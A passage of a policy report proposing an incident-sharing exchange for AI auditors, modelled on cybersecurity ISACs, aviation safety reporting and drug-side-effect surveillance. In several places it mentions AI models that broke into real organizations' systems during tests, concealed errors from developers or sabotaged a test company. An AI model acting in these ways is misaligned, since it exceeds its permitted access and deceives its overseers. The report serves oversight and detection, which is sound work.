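The recovery also depended heavily on one participant. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that a single cybersecurity platform, which joined in March 2024, supplied 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. Sharing could collapse again if that platform left. An exchange between AI auditors could easily have the same problem, because one firm may test most of the leading models.

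The service also had problems at its peak. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) draws on interviews with eight participants about 2019 and 2020, who said that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. Some were false alarms about harmless addresses or files. CISA said that sharing had risen by more than 162% in a year, but DHS OIG could not confirm the number, partly because CISA's own staff had no direct access to the databases.

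Eight interviews are weak evidence, and the companies interviewed for the 2025 review called the service useful. CISA had also tried to fix the quality problem by launching a new version in March 2022, with more room for context and a score showing whether other sources supported an indicator. The volume collapsed that year, so a better format was not enough to keep the main contributor.

False alarms would make more work for AI developers than for most users of this service. A company can block a suspicious web address in seconds, and unblock it if the warning was wrong. A developer that hears about a new kind of misbehavior may have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did. After a few searches that found nothing, developers would probably start to ignore the warnings.

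The British government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* warns that information may be inaccurate if a group shares it too soon, but may lose its value if the group waits too long. Auditors could first send a warning marked "unconfirmed", with a suggested log search that takes little effort to run, and then send a correction or a full report.

### The sharing bodies that AI already has

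The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, has the most developed information exchange in AI. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes.

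In the first year, members of the Frontier Model Forum exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that this helped them improve their safeguards, but gives no figures that would let outsiders judge whether it did.

All four developers affected by the Irregular affair had signed the agreement, but as far as the public record shows, it played no part. The known warnings came from OpenAI's public disclosure and from Irregular, although members may also have used the Forum's channel privately. Irregular had the clearest view of the common cause, but it was not a member and had no right to use the channel. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies rather than auditors.

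The Forum does support one argument for an auditors' exchange. It says that anomalies and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) often fall below the threshold for mandatory incident reports, and that voluntary channels are generally better suited to them. The point is reasonable, even though developers have an obvious interest in keeping minor faults out of mandatory reports. A regulator that received every odd transcript could overlook the serious ones.

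In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House ordered the creation of an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and there was no timeline. He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do, Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the center had opened. A separate private organization also calls itself the AI-ISAC.

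In July 2026 the White House announced another channel, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share intelligence on threats from AI agents (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). In October, Geller reported that CISA had no visible role in the government's next AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). It is therefore unclear who would push the AI-ISAC forward.

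IT-ISAC, the ISAC for information technology companies, thinks the government should not build a new center. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that phishing, another such tool, has no ISAC of its own. Existing centers already discuss AI threats with their members, know their own industries and have trusted ways to exchange secrets with the government.

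This argument is good for criminals who use AI, but much weaker for faults in the models themselves, which may involve no attacker. When a model hides its errors from its developer, a bank's security team can do little with the warning. Developers and auditors employ the people who could investigate.

### What a body for auditors would need

Cybersecurity's formats describe attacks, so auditors would also need a vocabulary for model behavior. VERIS can classify the intrusions in Irregular's tests as hacking and the misconfigured environment as error. But neither category covers how the model interpreted its surroundings, which a record should also show. Verizon would reject many audit findings because it accepts only incidents in which someone lost the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A model that sabotages an imaginary company in a test harms nobody, but auditors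 should compare such cases.

The structure of VERIS is still useful because its broad actions and narrower varieties would let auditors define an anomaly at both levels. This would have helped with Lynch and colleagues' results. Auditors could record "unauthorized interference" as the action and "concealed" or "disclosed" as the variety, then count anomalies at either level. They should also follow Verizon in separating "no" from "unknown". An auditor that could not read a model's reasoning may not know whether the model meant to hide something, so a field left blank should not count as evidence that the model was honest.

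Auditors would also join for different reasons than the members of existing bodies. A bank in FS-ISAC is usually the victim of the attack it reports, and the Cyber Threat Alliance's members mostly report on criminals. In the Frontier Model Forum, a developer that reports a weakness in its own model reveals it to competitors. The developer can leave out whatever embarrasses it most, and the other members may never find out.

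An auditor has less to lose from a client's fault because it didn't build the model, but it isn't neutral. The client pays its fees and may not hire it again, and sometimes the fault is partly the auditor's own, as Irregular's was. The required return for every engagement would help, because a custodian could notice when one auditor reports thousands of runs without any anomalies while others testing the same model keep finding them.

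Plans for new AI sharing bodies tend to overlook auditors. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security, and they ranked information and incident sharing second in importance. The paper recommends a system connecting "AI labs, industry, and government". Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, but its summary gives auditors no separate role in sharing. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose an AI-ISAC that would link developers with national security agencies.

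Developers would still need to receive the warnings, since only they can fix their models, but they wouldn't have to be members of the sharing body. Security firms in the Cyber Threat Alliance use what they learn from one another to protect customers who never see the original reports. Auditors could similarly check each client's records for an anomaly that another auditor had found, and tell the client only about its own model.

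## What has aviation learned from protected incident reports?

Pilots will report their own mistakes if nobody can use the reports to punish them, and competing airlines will pool those reports if they trust whoever holds them. But the reports prevent accidents only if someone studies the relevant ones and acts on them. US authorities had ample evidence of danger near Washington's Reagan National Airport before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

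### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. When the plane was 44 nautical miles away, a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The Boeing 727 hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people aboard died.

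About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made almost the same mistake on the same approach. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the earlier crew descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and noticed the error only when they reviewed the approach afterward. They told their employer, which had started a program that January for pilots to report incidents anonymously and without punishment.

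A representative of the airline, which the NTSB did not name, contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tower at Dulles and came to believe that controllers would issue this clearance closer to the airport in future. The airline also went over the approach with several of its other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA, and warned only its own crews.

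The airline had promised not to release information that would identify anyone involved, but it could still have told TWA about the error without naming the crew. However, several other pilots had read the chart correctly, so the crew's misreading looked like an isolated slip.

Other organizations already had more of the evidence. TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that unclear approach clearances could lead to disaster. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then canceled the notice six months later. The Air Force had raised the same problem and was still corresponding with the FAA about it ten days after the crash. FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the clearance, but the NTSB found that the evidence did not support this. A channel between airlines might have prevented the crash of Flight 514 by carrying the October warning to TWA's crews,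 but the FAA had already known about the underlying problem for four years.

### Why NASA receives the reports

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers had kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report to a new program, but this meant reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The following year the FAA brought in NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since, with FAA sponsorship.

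Pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can send reports. Each report comes with a strip with the sender's name and telephone number. NASA's specialists first look for urgent hazards and alert the people who can deal with them. If a report is unclear, an analyst may call the sender. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the sender as proof of reporting.

NASA analysts who need to call the sender of a report must do so before NASA returns the identification strip, because afterward nobody there can trace the sender. Analysts combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and code each record so that others can search for it. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the public database goes back to 1988, and NASA also issues bulletins, publishes newsletters and holds monthly safety calls.

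Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
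- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A separate regulation prevents the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement. The program does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can still learn about a violation in other ways, such as from radar, so a pilot who suspects that someone noticed has good reason to file promptly.

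### How competing airlines pool their data

ASRS collects individual accounts. Airlines run their own reporting programs, in which a committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews each report. They also download data from their aircraft's flight recorders. Since 2007 they have pooled the reports and flight data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry set up together.

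The custodian is the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA. Airlines would be unlikely to give raw safety data to one another or to the inspectors who oversee them, but MITRE can hold it because it is neither an airline nor a regulator. According to ASIAS's *About*, each participant still owns the data it submits, no other participant can see that data directly, and MITRE must have no commercial interest in it. Anyone who wants to use the pooled data has to request results from MITRE instead of taking a copy.

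An executive board of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies must approve every analysis MITRE does, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. At the time, the board allowed five kinds: searches for unknown hazards, detailed studies of a chosen topic, monitoring of known risks, checks on whether a safety measure had worked, and benchmarks. ASIAS does not investigate individual events, but a participant can request a broader analysis in response to one.

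Since 2010, airlines have been able to use the benchmarks to compare their own rates with the other airlines' aggregate rates. For example, an airline with 12 unstable landings per 10,000 flights might learn that the overall rate is 8, but not which airlines do better. The comparison requires all airlines to count the same thing, but they categorized their reports inconsistently, so MITRE translates the reports into one set of categories, partly with automatic classifiers.

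The pool's rules also limit what outsiders can see:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| MITRE | Everything that participants submit |
| An airline | Its own data, and aggregate results |
| FAA inspectors (as of 2013) | No confidential data, only material from non-confidential sources |
| Accident investigators | Aggregate results about a particular US airline accident, if the board approves |
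| The public | Safety alerts and whatever else the board agrees to release |

Keeping inspectors out is the main protection against punishment, but it also keeps useful data from them. In a survey by the DOT Office of Inspector General, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS said that national trends from the confidential data would improve their oversight. ASIAS's published principles allow participants to use the information only to find, monitor and reduce safety problems. The principles don't mention marketing, but an airline that advertised its benchmark would break that rule. Even without that rule, the airline couldn't name a competitor that had done worse.

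Seven airlines joined ASIAS in 2007. By 2025 it had more than 275 participants, most of them not airlines. The NTSB counted 45 participating airlines in 2024. It says the shared data includes hundreds of thousands of safety reports, recorder data from more than 32 million flights, and radar data from more than 120 million.

### What the pool has achieved

The first study looked at warnings that an aircraft was too close to the ground. Crews had reported a growing number of false or overcautious warnings in Northern California, and analysts used the pooled data to find other places with the same problem. The industry adopted three safety measures as a result. In 2014 it adopted its first measures based entirely on pooled data, without waiting for an accident or incident.

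Aircraft approaching two parallel runways at Denver kept setting off each other's collision alarms. ASIAS supplied analysis to the team that assessed the risk, and in 2022 the airport adopted an approach path that keeps the aircraft farther apart. ASIAS's *About* describes this as the end of a decade-long effort.

These changes affected how people fly, but nobody knows how many accidents they prevented. ASIAS counts more than 150 studies and 24 voluntary safety measures, which shows that the industry uses the results. The best-known improvement in American airline safety, an 83% fall in the rate of fatal accidents, came before ASIAS, which was just starting when the industry announced the improvement in the fall of 2007.

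### Thousands of close approaches before January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines, that was about to land at Reagan National. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a published route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot altitude limit could have as little as 75 feet of clearance below a landing jet, or less if it strayed toward the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

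Investigators found evidence of the danger in almost every system they examined:

| Source | Period | Encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data analyzed by ASIAS | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 feet and 200 feet |
| FAA flight tracks on two helicopter routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet |
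| Airliners' flight recorders | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 alarms telling pilots how to avoid a collision |
| Airline pilots' reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports |
| ASRS | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | None |

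The sources overlap, so the rows can't be added up. The larger numbers also include many passes that were probably safe, since helicopter pilots often had permission to keep clear of airplanes by sight. ASIAS's radar data contains 15,214 close encounters under one definition and 85 under another. The FAA had no standard definition. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that early and later estimates conflicted.

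Even the strictest count comes to about two encounters a month. In written reports, pilots and controllers complained of helicopters flying above their altitude limit, missed radio calls and controllers doing two jobs at once. In April 2024, an airline pilot told ASRS about a helicopter about 300 feet below the plane on the approach from the north, and asked for better separation.

### Why nobody acted

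The FAA had flight tracks showing that about half of the helicopters on the northern part of the route, which included the collision site, had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. But it used the tracks mainly to study efficiency and had not checked them for altitude violations. ASIAS had access to the data on close encounters but did not actively monitor it.

The analyses that the FAA and ASIAS did run combined all of an airport's traffic, and Reagan National did not stand out. Its rate of collision-avoidance alarms was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But those alarms don't sound below about 900 feet, so the rate left out encounters at the altitudes where jets and helicopters came closest. A less urgent traffic warning works at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to record it.

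Reviewers also dismissed events that automatic systems flagged. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that an automatic risk detector had picked out 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and the rules allowed a controller to leave a helicopter pilot to avoid a jet by sight.

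The data pool also had gaps. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, request data from the FAA or monitor its own helicopters' flight data for safety. PSA did take part, but it could not see the radar-based encounter data, and its ASIAS results arrived three to six months late. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

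The controllers in the tower already knew about the danger. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior FAA managers never explained why they did not adopt the proposal. The group also asked for a "hotspot" warning on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because hotspots were a category for movement on the ground. Homendy reported that some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and that one specialist would not talk to investigators until she had retired.

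The NTSB gave more weight to inaction than to poor data sharing. *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes in the probable cause the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. It lists the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. Like Irregular, the FAA had enough evidence to see the pattern by itself. More sharing would mainly have helped the Army and the other helicopter operators, which each had one piece of the evidence or none.

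### What AI auditors could copy

The custodian is the easiest part to copy. AI auditors could send their findings to a body that neither builds nor audits models, keep the ownership terms that their clients agreed to, and receive only approved results in return. But the custodian would need a duty to tell the parties to an event that they were involved, which ASIAS lacked in practice. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA notify them while the data still exists. In AI, the custodian would notify the developer and its auditor without having to reveal who else had the problem.

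The custodian should also break its figures down by type of test. Suppose a fault occurs only in hacking exercises, once in every 500, and these exercises make up 2% of all audit runs. The overall rate is then 1 in 25,000, which would look reassuringly low, like Reagan National's alarm rate. The custodian should also record what each auditor's monitoring cannot detect, so that nobody mistakes a failure to detect faults for an absence of faults.

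Benchmarks will be less useful to AI auditors than they are in aviation. Reagan National had 944,179 commercial operations in 39 months, by similar aircraft on much the same paths, whereas Anthropic's first search for intrusions covered 141,006 runs. Developers may also replace a model within months, so a comparison that arrives half a year late could describe a model that nobody uses any more. However, an auditor can repeat a test hundreds of times in a day, which can't be done safely with a near miss. An exchange between auditors should therefore send out the test along with the warning, so that recipients can measure how often the anomaly occurs in current models.

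The incentives differ even more. A pilot who writes to ASRS is usually reporting their own mistake, and the main threat is a penalty that the FAA can waive. An auditor is mostly reporting on the company that pays it and risks losing that client, which no regulator can prevent. Removing names doesn't help much, because the client knows which auditor it hired. Requiring a report on every engagement would help here too, since a client could not blame its auditor for choosing to report. ASRS is a better model for individual employees of auditors and developers, who could report their own errors to an outside body much as pilots do.

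Aviation's penalty waiver might not have covered the Irregular incident. Irregular heard from Anthropic on 27 July, so a ten-day limit would have run until 6 August, and Irregular says it notified all the affected developers before then. But the waiver excludes accidents and crimes, and the incident might have counted as one or the other because the models had entered real organizations' systems. If auditors copied the aviation terms unchanged, an auditor that reported a model's failed break-in would be protected, but one that reported a successful break-in might not be.

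Someone also has to respond to the warnings that a reporting system produces. In aviation, the industry's safety team decides whether to adopt measures based on ASIAS findings, while the tower controllers' proposals could go unanswered. An exchange for AI auditors could ask each developer that receives a serious warning to tell the custodian in writing, within a fixed time, whether it has searched for the fault, what it found and whether it has fixed the fault. To stay within competition law, developers would reply separately and leave out their release plans.

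## How does drug safety find a pattern in scattered reports?

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and check whether an illness comes up more often in reports about one drug than in reports about the rest. This method can identify a possible side effect from a dozen cases, but it can't establish how common the illness is or whether the drug caused it. To answer those questions, the US regulator can send queries to insurers and health systems, which search their own records and usually return only totals. AI auditors could copy both methods. Unlike people who report drug reactions, they would also know how many times nothing went wrong.

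### From one doctor's suspicion to a warning

A doctor whose patient falls ill after taking a new drug is in much the same position as an auditor who has seen one odd run. The illness may be a coincidence, and the doctor can't tell whether other doctors have seen it too. Regulators therefore ask doctors to report suspected reactions without waiting for proof, a practice called spontaneous reporting.

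In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected drug reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the drug's manufacturer. Their reports are voluntary, but manufacturers must pass on those they receive to the FDA, according to NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from a government research center. Manufacturers have 15 days to send urgent reports, which Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* defines as reports of a serious outcome from a reaction that the drug's label doesn't yet describe.

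The FDA kept drug reports in a database called FAERS until March 2026, when it moved them to a new system, AEMS. The European Union has its own database, EudraVigilance, and a center in Sweden maintains a third, VigiBase, for the World Health Organization. VigiBase has reports from more than 150 countries, so a reaction too rare to notice in any one country may still stand out there.

A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction. Companies submit reports in a common international format. The FDA codes reactions with a standard medical dictionary, so "threw up" and "vomiting" count as the same event.

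US rules direct companies to replace the patient's name with a code, and generally forbid the FDA to reveal who made a voluntary report. When the FDA opened a public dashboard of its reports, it left out the written accounts of individual cases. People who wanted those accounts still had to file a records request, according to RAPS's *FDA Launches Searchable Adverse Event Database*.

These protections hide the identities of the people involved, but not the name of the product. Anyone can look up the reports on a named drug, and so on the company that makes it. AI auditors can't simply adopt these rules, because they would have to hide the developer's identity, which is roughly what drug regulators publish.

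FDA staff regularly review the reports and publish a quarterly list of drugs with potential signals, or hints that deserve investigation. In *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, the FDA stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug has the risk. After evaluating the signal, the FDA may do nothing, gather more data, change the label, require a plan for managing the risk, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

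A signal can come from a single case report rather than from statistics. The FDA found one published account of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. It then used health records to measure how often children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar dropped, and eventually approved a new warning for these drugs, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

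### Counting reports in a two-by-two table

With larger numbers of reports, analysts look for disproportionality, which means that a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all the others. In the invented AI example below, auditors have reported 2,200 anomalies across a pool of systems, some of which share a component such as a base model or a test environment.

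| | Anomaly A | Other anomalies | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with the component | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| Other systems | c = 30 | d = 1,970 | 2,000 |
| Total | 42 | 2,158 | 2,200 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 6% ÷ 1.5% = 4.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

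ROR = ad / bc ≈ 4.2.

The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 8.3. Analysts calculate the limits by taking the ratio's natural logarithm, adding and subtracting 1.96√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiating both results.

The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports to expect if the anomaly had nothing to do with the component. Here that is 200 × 42 / 2,200, or about 3.8. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, a study of antifungal drugs, gives the formula as

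IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)],

which is about 1.5 in this case. A value of 0 would mean that the reports matched expectations, and each additional point means roughly twice as many as expected. The lower limit is IC − 3.3(observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(observed + 0.5)^(−3/2), or about 0.55.

The 0.5s keep tiny numbers from producing huge scores. If auditors expected 0.02 reports and received one, the raw ratio would be 50, but the IC would again be about 1.5. Its lower limit would be −2.3, so the report would not count as a signal.

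The thresholds in this table come from a study of lung cancer drugs, *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* (2026).

| Measure | Usual threshold | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared value of at least 4 | 4.0, with chi-squared of about 17 |
| ROR | At least 3 cases, and a lower limit above 1 | 12 cases, with a lower limit of 2.1 |
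| IC | Lower limit above 0 | 0.55 |

Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from those expected by chance, and the figure here includes the standard correction for small samples. Anomaly A passes all three tests comfortably.

The thresholds are conventions, and researchers vary them. *Adverse events of hepatic anti-fibrotic agents*, which uses the public version of VigiBase, also requires the ROR itself to exceed 2. Testing many combinations in a pool will also produce false signals. With 50 components and 40 types of anomaly, there are 2,000 tables to check, and a test that is wrong 2.5% of the time could flag about 50 of them by chance. The lung cancer study adjusts its results for this. Auditors should do the same, or treat the first pass as a list of things to look at.

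### Why the rows should be components

Comparing developers with one another will hide a fault they all share. A table with one row per developer has this problem, though that layout might seem natural because auditors organize their work by developer.

Suppose the 2,200 reports come equally from six developers, each of which uses the component in some of its systems. Anomaly A would then account for about 7 of each developer's 367 reports. Each developer's PRR against the other five would be 1.0, so nobody would see a signal. Sorting the same reports by component instead gives the ratio of 4.0.

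Drug regulators face the same problem when several companies sell the same medicine. Comparing only the companies would hide a side effect of the shared active ingredient, so regulators can group the reports by ingredient or by a class of similar drugs.

One report can go into several tables, because a system has a base model, training data, a scoring program and a test environment. If the auditor doesn't know all of these parts, the custodian has to ask the developer. In the Irregular affair, the test environment would have been the useful row.

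Sorting by component also has limits. If every system in the pool uses a component, there are no systems without it to compare against. If two components always occur together, auditors can't tell from the reports which one is responsible. And they can't sort reports by a cause that nobody has recorded, such as a training method that spread informally between companies.

### What the reports leave out

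Most drug reactions never reach a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many reached the authorities. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs. In Canada, doctors and others reported only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, to the national program, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

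There is little sign that reporting has improved. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still cites an estimate that professionals report only 6% to 10% of reactions. It reviews 65 later studies of why they underreport. Not knowing what to report, or how, came up in 86% of the studies, lack of time or motivation in 85%, fear of a lawsuit in 29%, and confidentiality in 9%. In 28% of the studies, some professionals thought that one case could add nothing to medical knowledge. An auditor with a single odd run might think the same about their own finding.

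Auditors have more reason than doctors to worry about breaching confidentiality, because their clients are companies with the legal resources to sue. But an exchange could remove every legal obstacle and still receive few reports if the form takes an afternoon to fill in and nobody has explained what counts as an anomaly.

Under-reporting doesn't always bias the reporting odds ratio, as van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002) showed. Suppose auditors report only a tenth of all cases of anomaly A, and are also half as likely to report anything about systems with the component. The first habit cuts a and c to a tenth, the second halves a and b, and both cancel out in ad/bc. The ratio is biased if the habits depend on each other, for instance if auditors suspect the component and so are more likely to report anomaly A in systems that contain it.

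Under-reporting still delays signals. If auditors reported 6% of cases, the 12 reports in the example would represent 200 cases, and it would take about 50 cases to produce the minimum of three reports.

Duplicate reports can create false signals in these ratios, just as they can in a simple count of cases. The FDA acknowledges that its own system contains many duplicates, which can arise when a patient and a company both report the same event. If the 12 reports of anomaly A were really six cases, each reported twice, the corrected PRR would still look high at about 2.1. But chi-squared would fall from about 17 to 1.9, and the signal would fail all three tests.

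Publicity can also affect the count, because people report what they have just read about, an effect called stimulated reporting. How common it is in the FDA's data is an open question, and Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, describe it as an assumption that people sometimes cite against the database. In a small pool, the effect could be large. Suppose anomaly A is no more common with the component than without it, and accounts for 3 of the 200 reports. If a news story about the component then prompts ten more reports of anomaly A, the PRR rises from 1.0 to 4.1. Publicity can hide a real signal too. In the original example, 90 extra reports of anomaly A on other systems would lower the PRR from 4.0 to about 1.0.

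Something like stimulated reporting happened in the summer of 2026, when one disclosure prompted others. Counting cases by disclosure date would make them look like an outbreak that began in late July, although Anthropic's earliest known case dated from January. Each report therefore needs the dates of both the event and the report, and preferably a note on what prompted the search.

The most basic gap is that nobody knows how many people took the drug without reporting anything. Disproportionality can be calculated without that number but doesn't supply it, and the FDA warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. A popular drug may have more reports simply because more people take it, as openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* points out, and a rise in the total probably reflects better reporting.

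### Sending the question to the data

The FDA has a second system, called Sentinel, for questions it can't answer from reports. Sentinel uses insurance claims and other health records, which cover people who took a drug without trouble as well as those who became ill. It currently receives new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

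The FDA doesn't hold these records. It had no power to demand them, so it had to persuade insurers and health systems to take part. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* explains that this is why the FDA left them in control of their own data. In return, each had to convert its records into a common format so that the same program could run on all of them. During the conversion, they remove or mask details that directly identify patients.

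The Sentinel Coordinating Center (2015) describes a query in six steps:

1. The coordinating center writes the question as a computer program and submits it.
2. Each data holder retrieves the program.
3. The data holder reviews it and runs it on its own records.
4. The data holder reviews the results.
5. The data holder returns the results over a secure network.
6. The center combines the results from all the data holders.

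Data holders can therefore object both to the question and to what the answer would reveal. They normally send back totals, but may send individual patients' records, without names, if a question requires them. The center can see which data holder sent each result, but it usually doesn't tell the FDA, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*. The center's role is much like that of the custodian in an AI exchange, except that the center never needs to hold most of the raw data.

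For example, it helped to answer whether GLP-1 receptor agonists, a popular class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs that includes Wegovy and Zepbound, make people suicidal. The FDA began to investigate in July 2023 after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior in patients taking them. Such reports are hard to interpret because some people in any large group of patients will have suicidal thoughts whatever drugs they take.

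The Sentinel study covered 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes at ten data holders. It compared new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of SGLT2 inhibitors, another type of diabetes drug. The groups were easier to compare because both had the same disease and had recently begun a new treatment. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with SGLT2 inhibitors. The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports a hazard ratio of 0.93, where 1 would mean equal risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.08. A comparison with a third type of diabetes drug gave almost the same result.

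Insurance claims record treatment for self-harm, not thoughts of suicide, and this comparison didn't include people who took the drugs only to lose weight. Individual clinical trials had too few cases to give a precise estimate, so the FDA (2026) combined 91 of them, with 107,910 patients, and again found no increase in risk. In January 2026, two and a half years after it started looking, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it.

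Both this investigation and the one on beta-blockers started with case reports, and the FDA later used Sentinel to test the suspicions. The FDA also uses Sentinel to search for problems that nobody has suggested. By the end of 2024, those searches had produced two statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. An AI exchange would probably need reports too, because somebody has to notice an odd run before anyone knows what to search for.

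The FDA now plans to replace this design. In meetings with drug companies in November 2025, it described a future version, Sentinel 3.0, that would hold all the data on one central platform where FDA staff could analyze them directly. The agency expects this to provide more clinical detail and reduce its need for outside help, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). In March 2026 it was still doing market research for the new version, and it signed an 18-month contract to keep the current one running, HigherGov (2026) reports.

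Slower, less detailed answers are a real argument against leaving data with each holder. But the FDA expects a contractor to buy or license the records it needs, whereas AI developers are unlikely to sell transcripts of their unreleased models at any price a custodian could pay. In AI, the choice may be between distributed searches and no searches at all.

### What auditors could add

Auditors could run a simple version of Sentinel with far fewer participants. The custodian would send each auditor a search program to run on its own transcripts. The auditor would check the output and report how many runs it searched and how many matched. Clients would have to permit such searches in their contracts, and auditors would need to store transcripts in a common format. Cryptography could hide each auditor's figures from the custodian, but with so few developers, even a total can be revealing.

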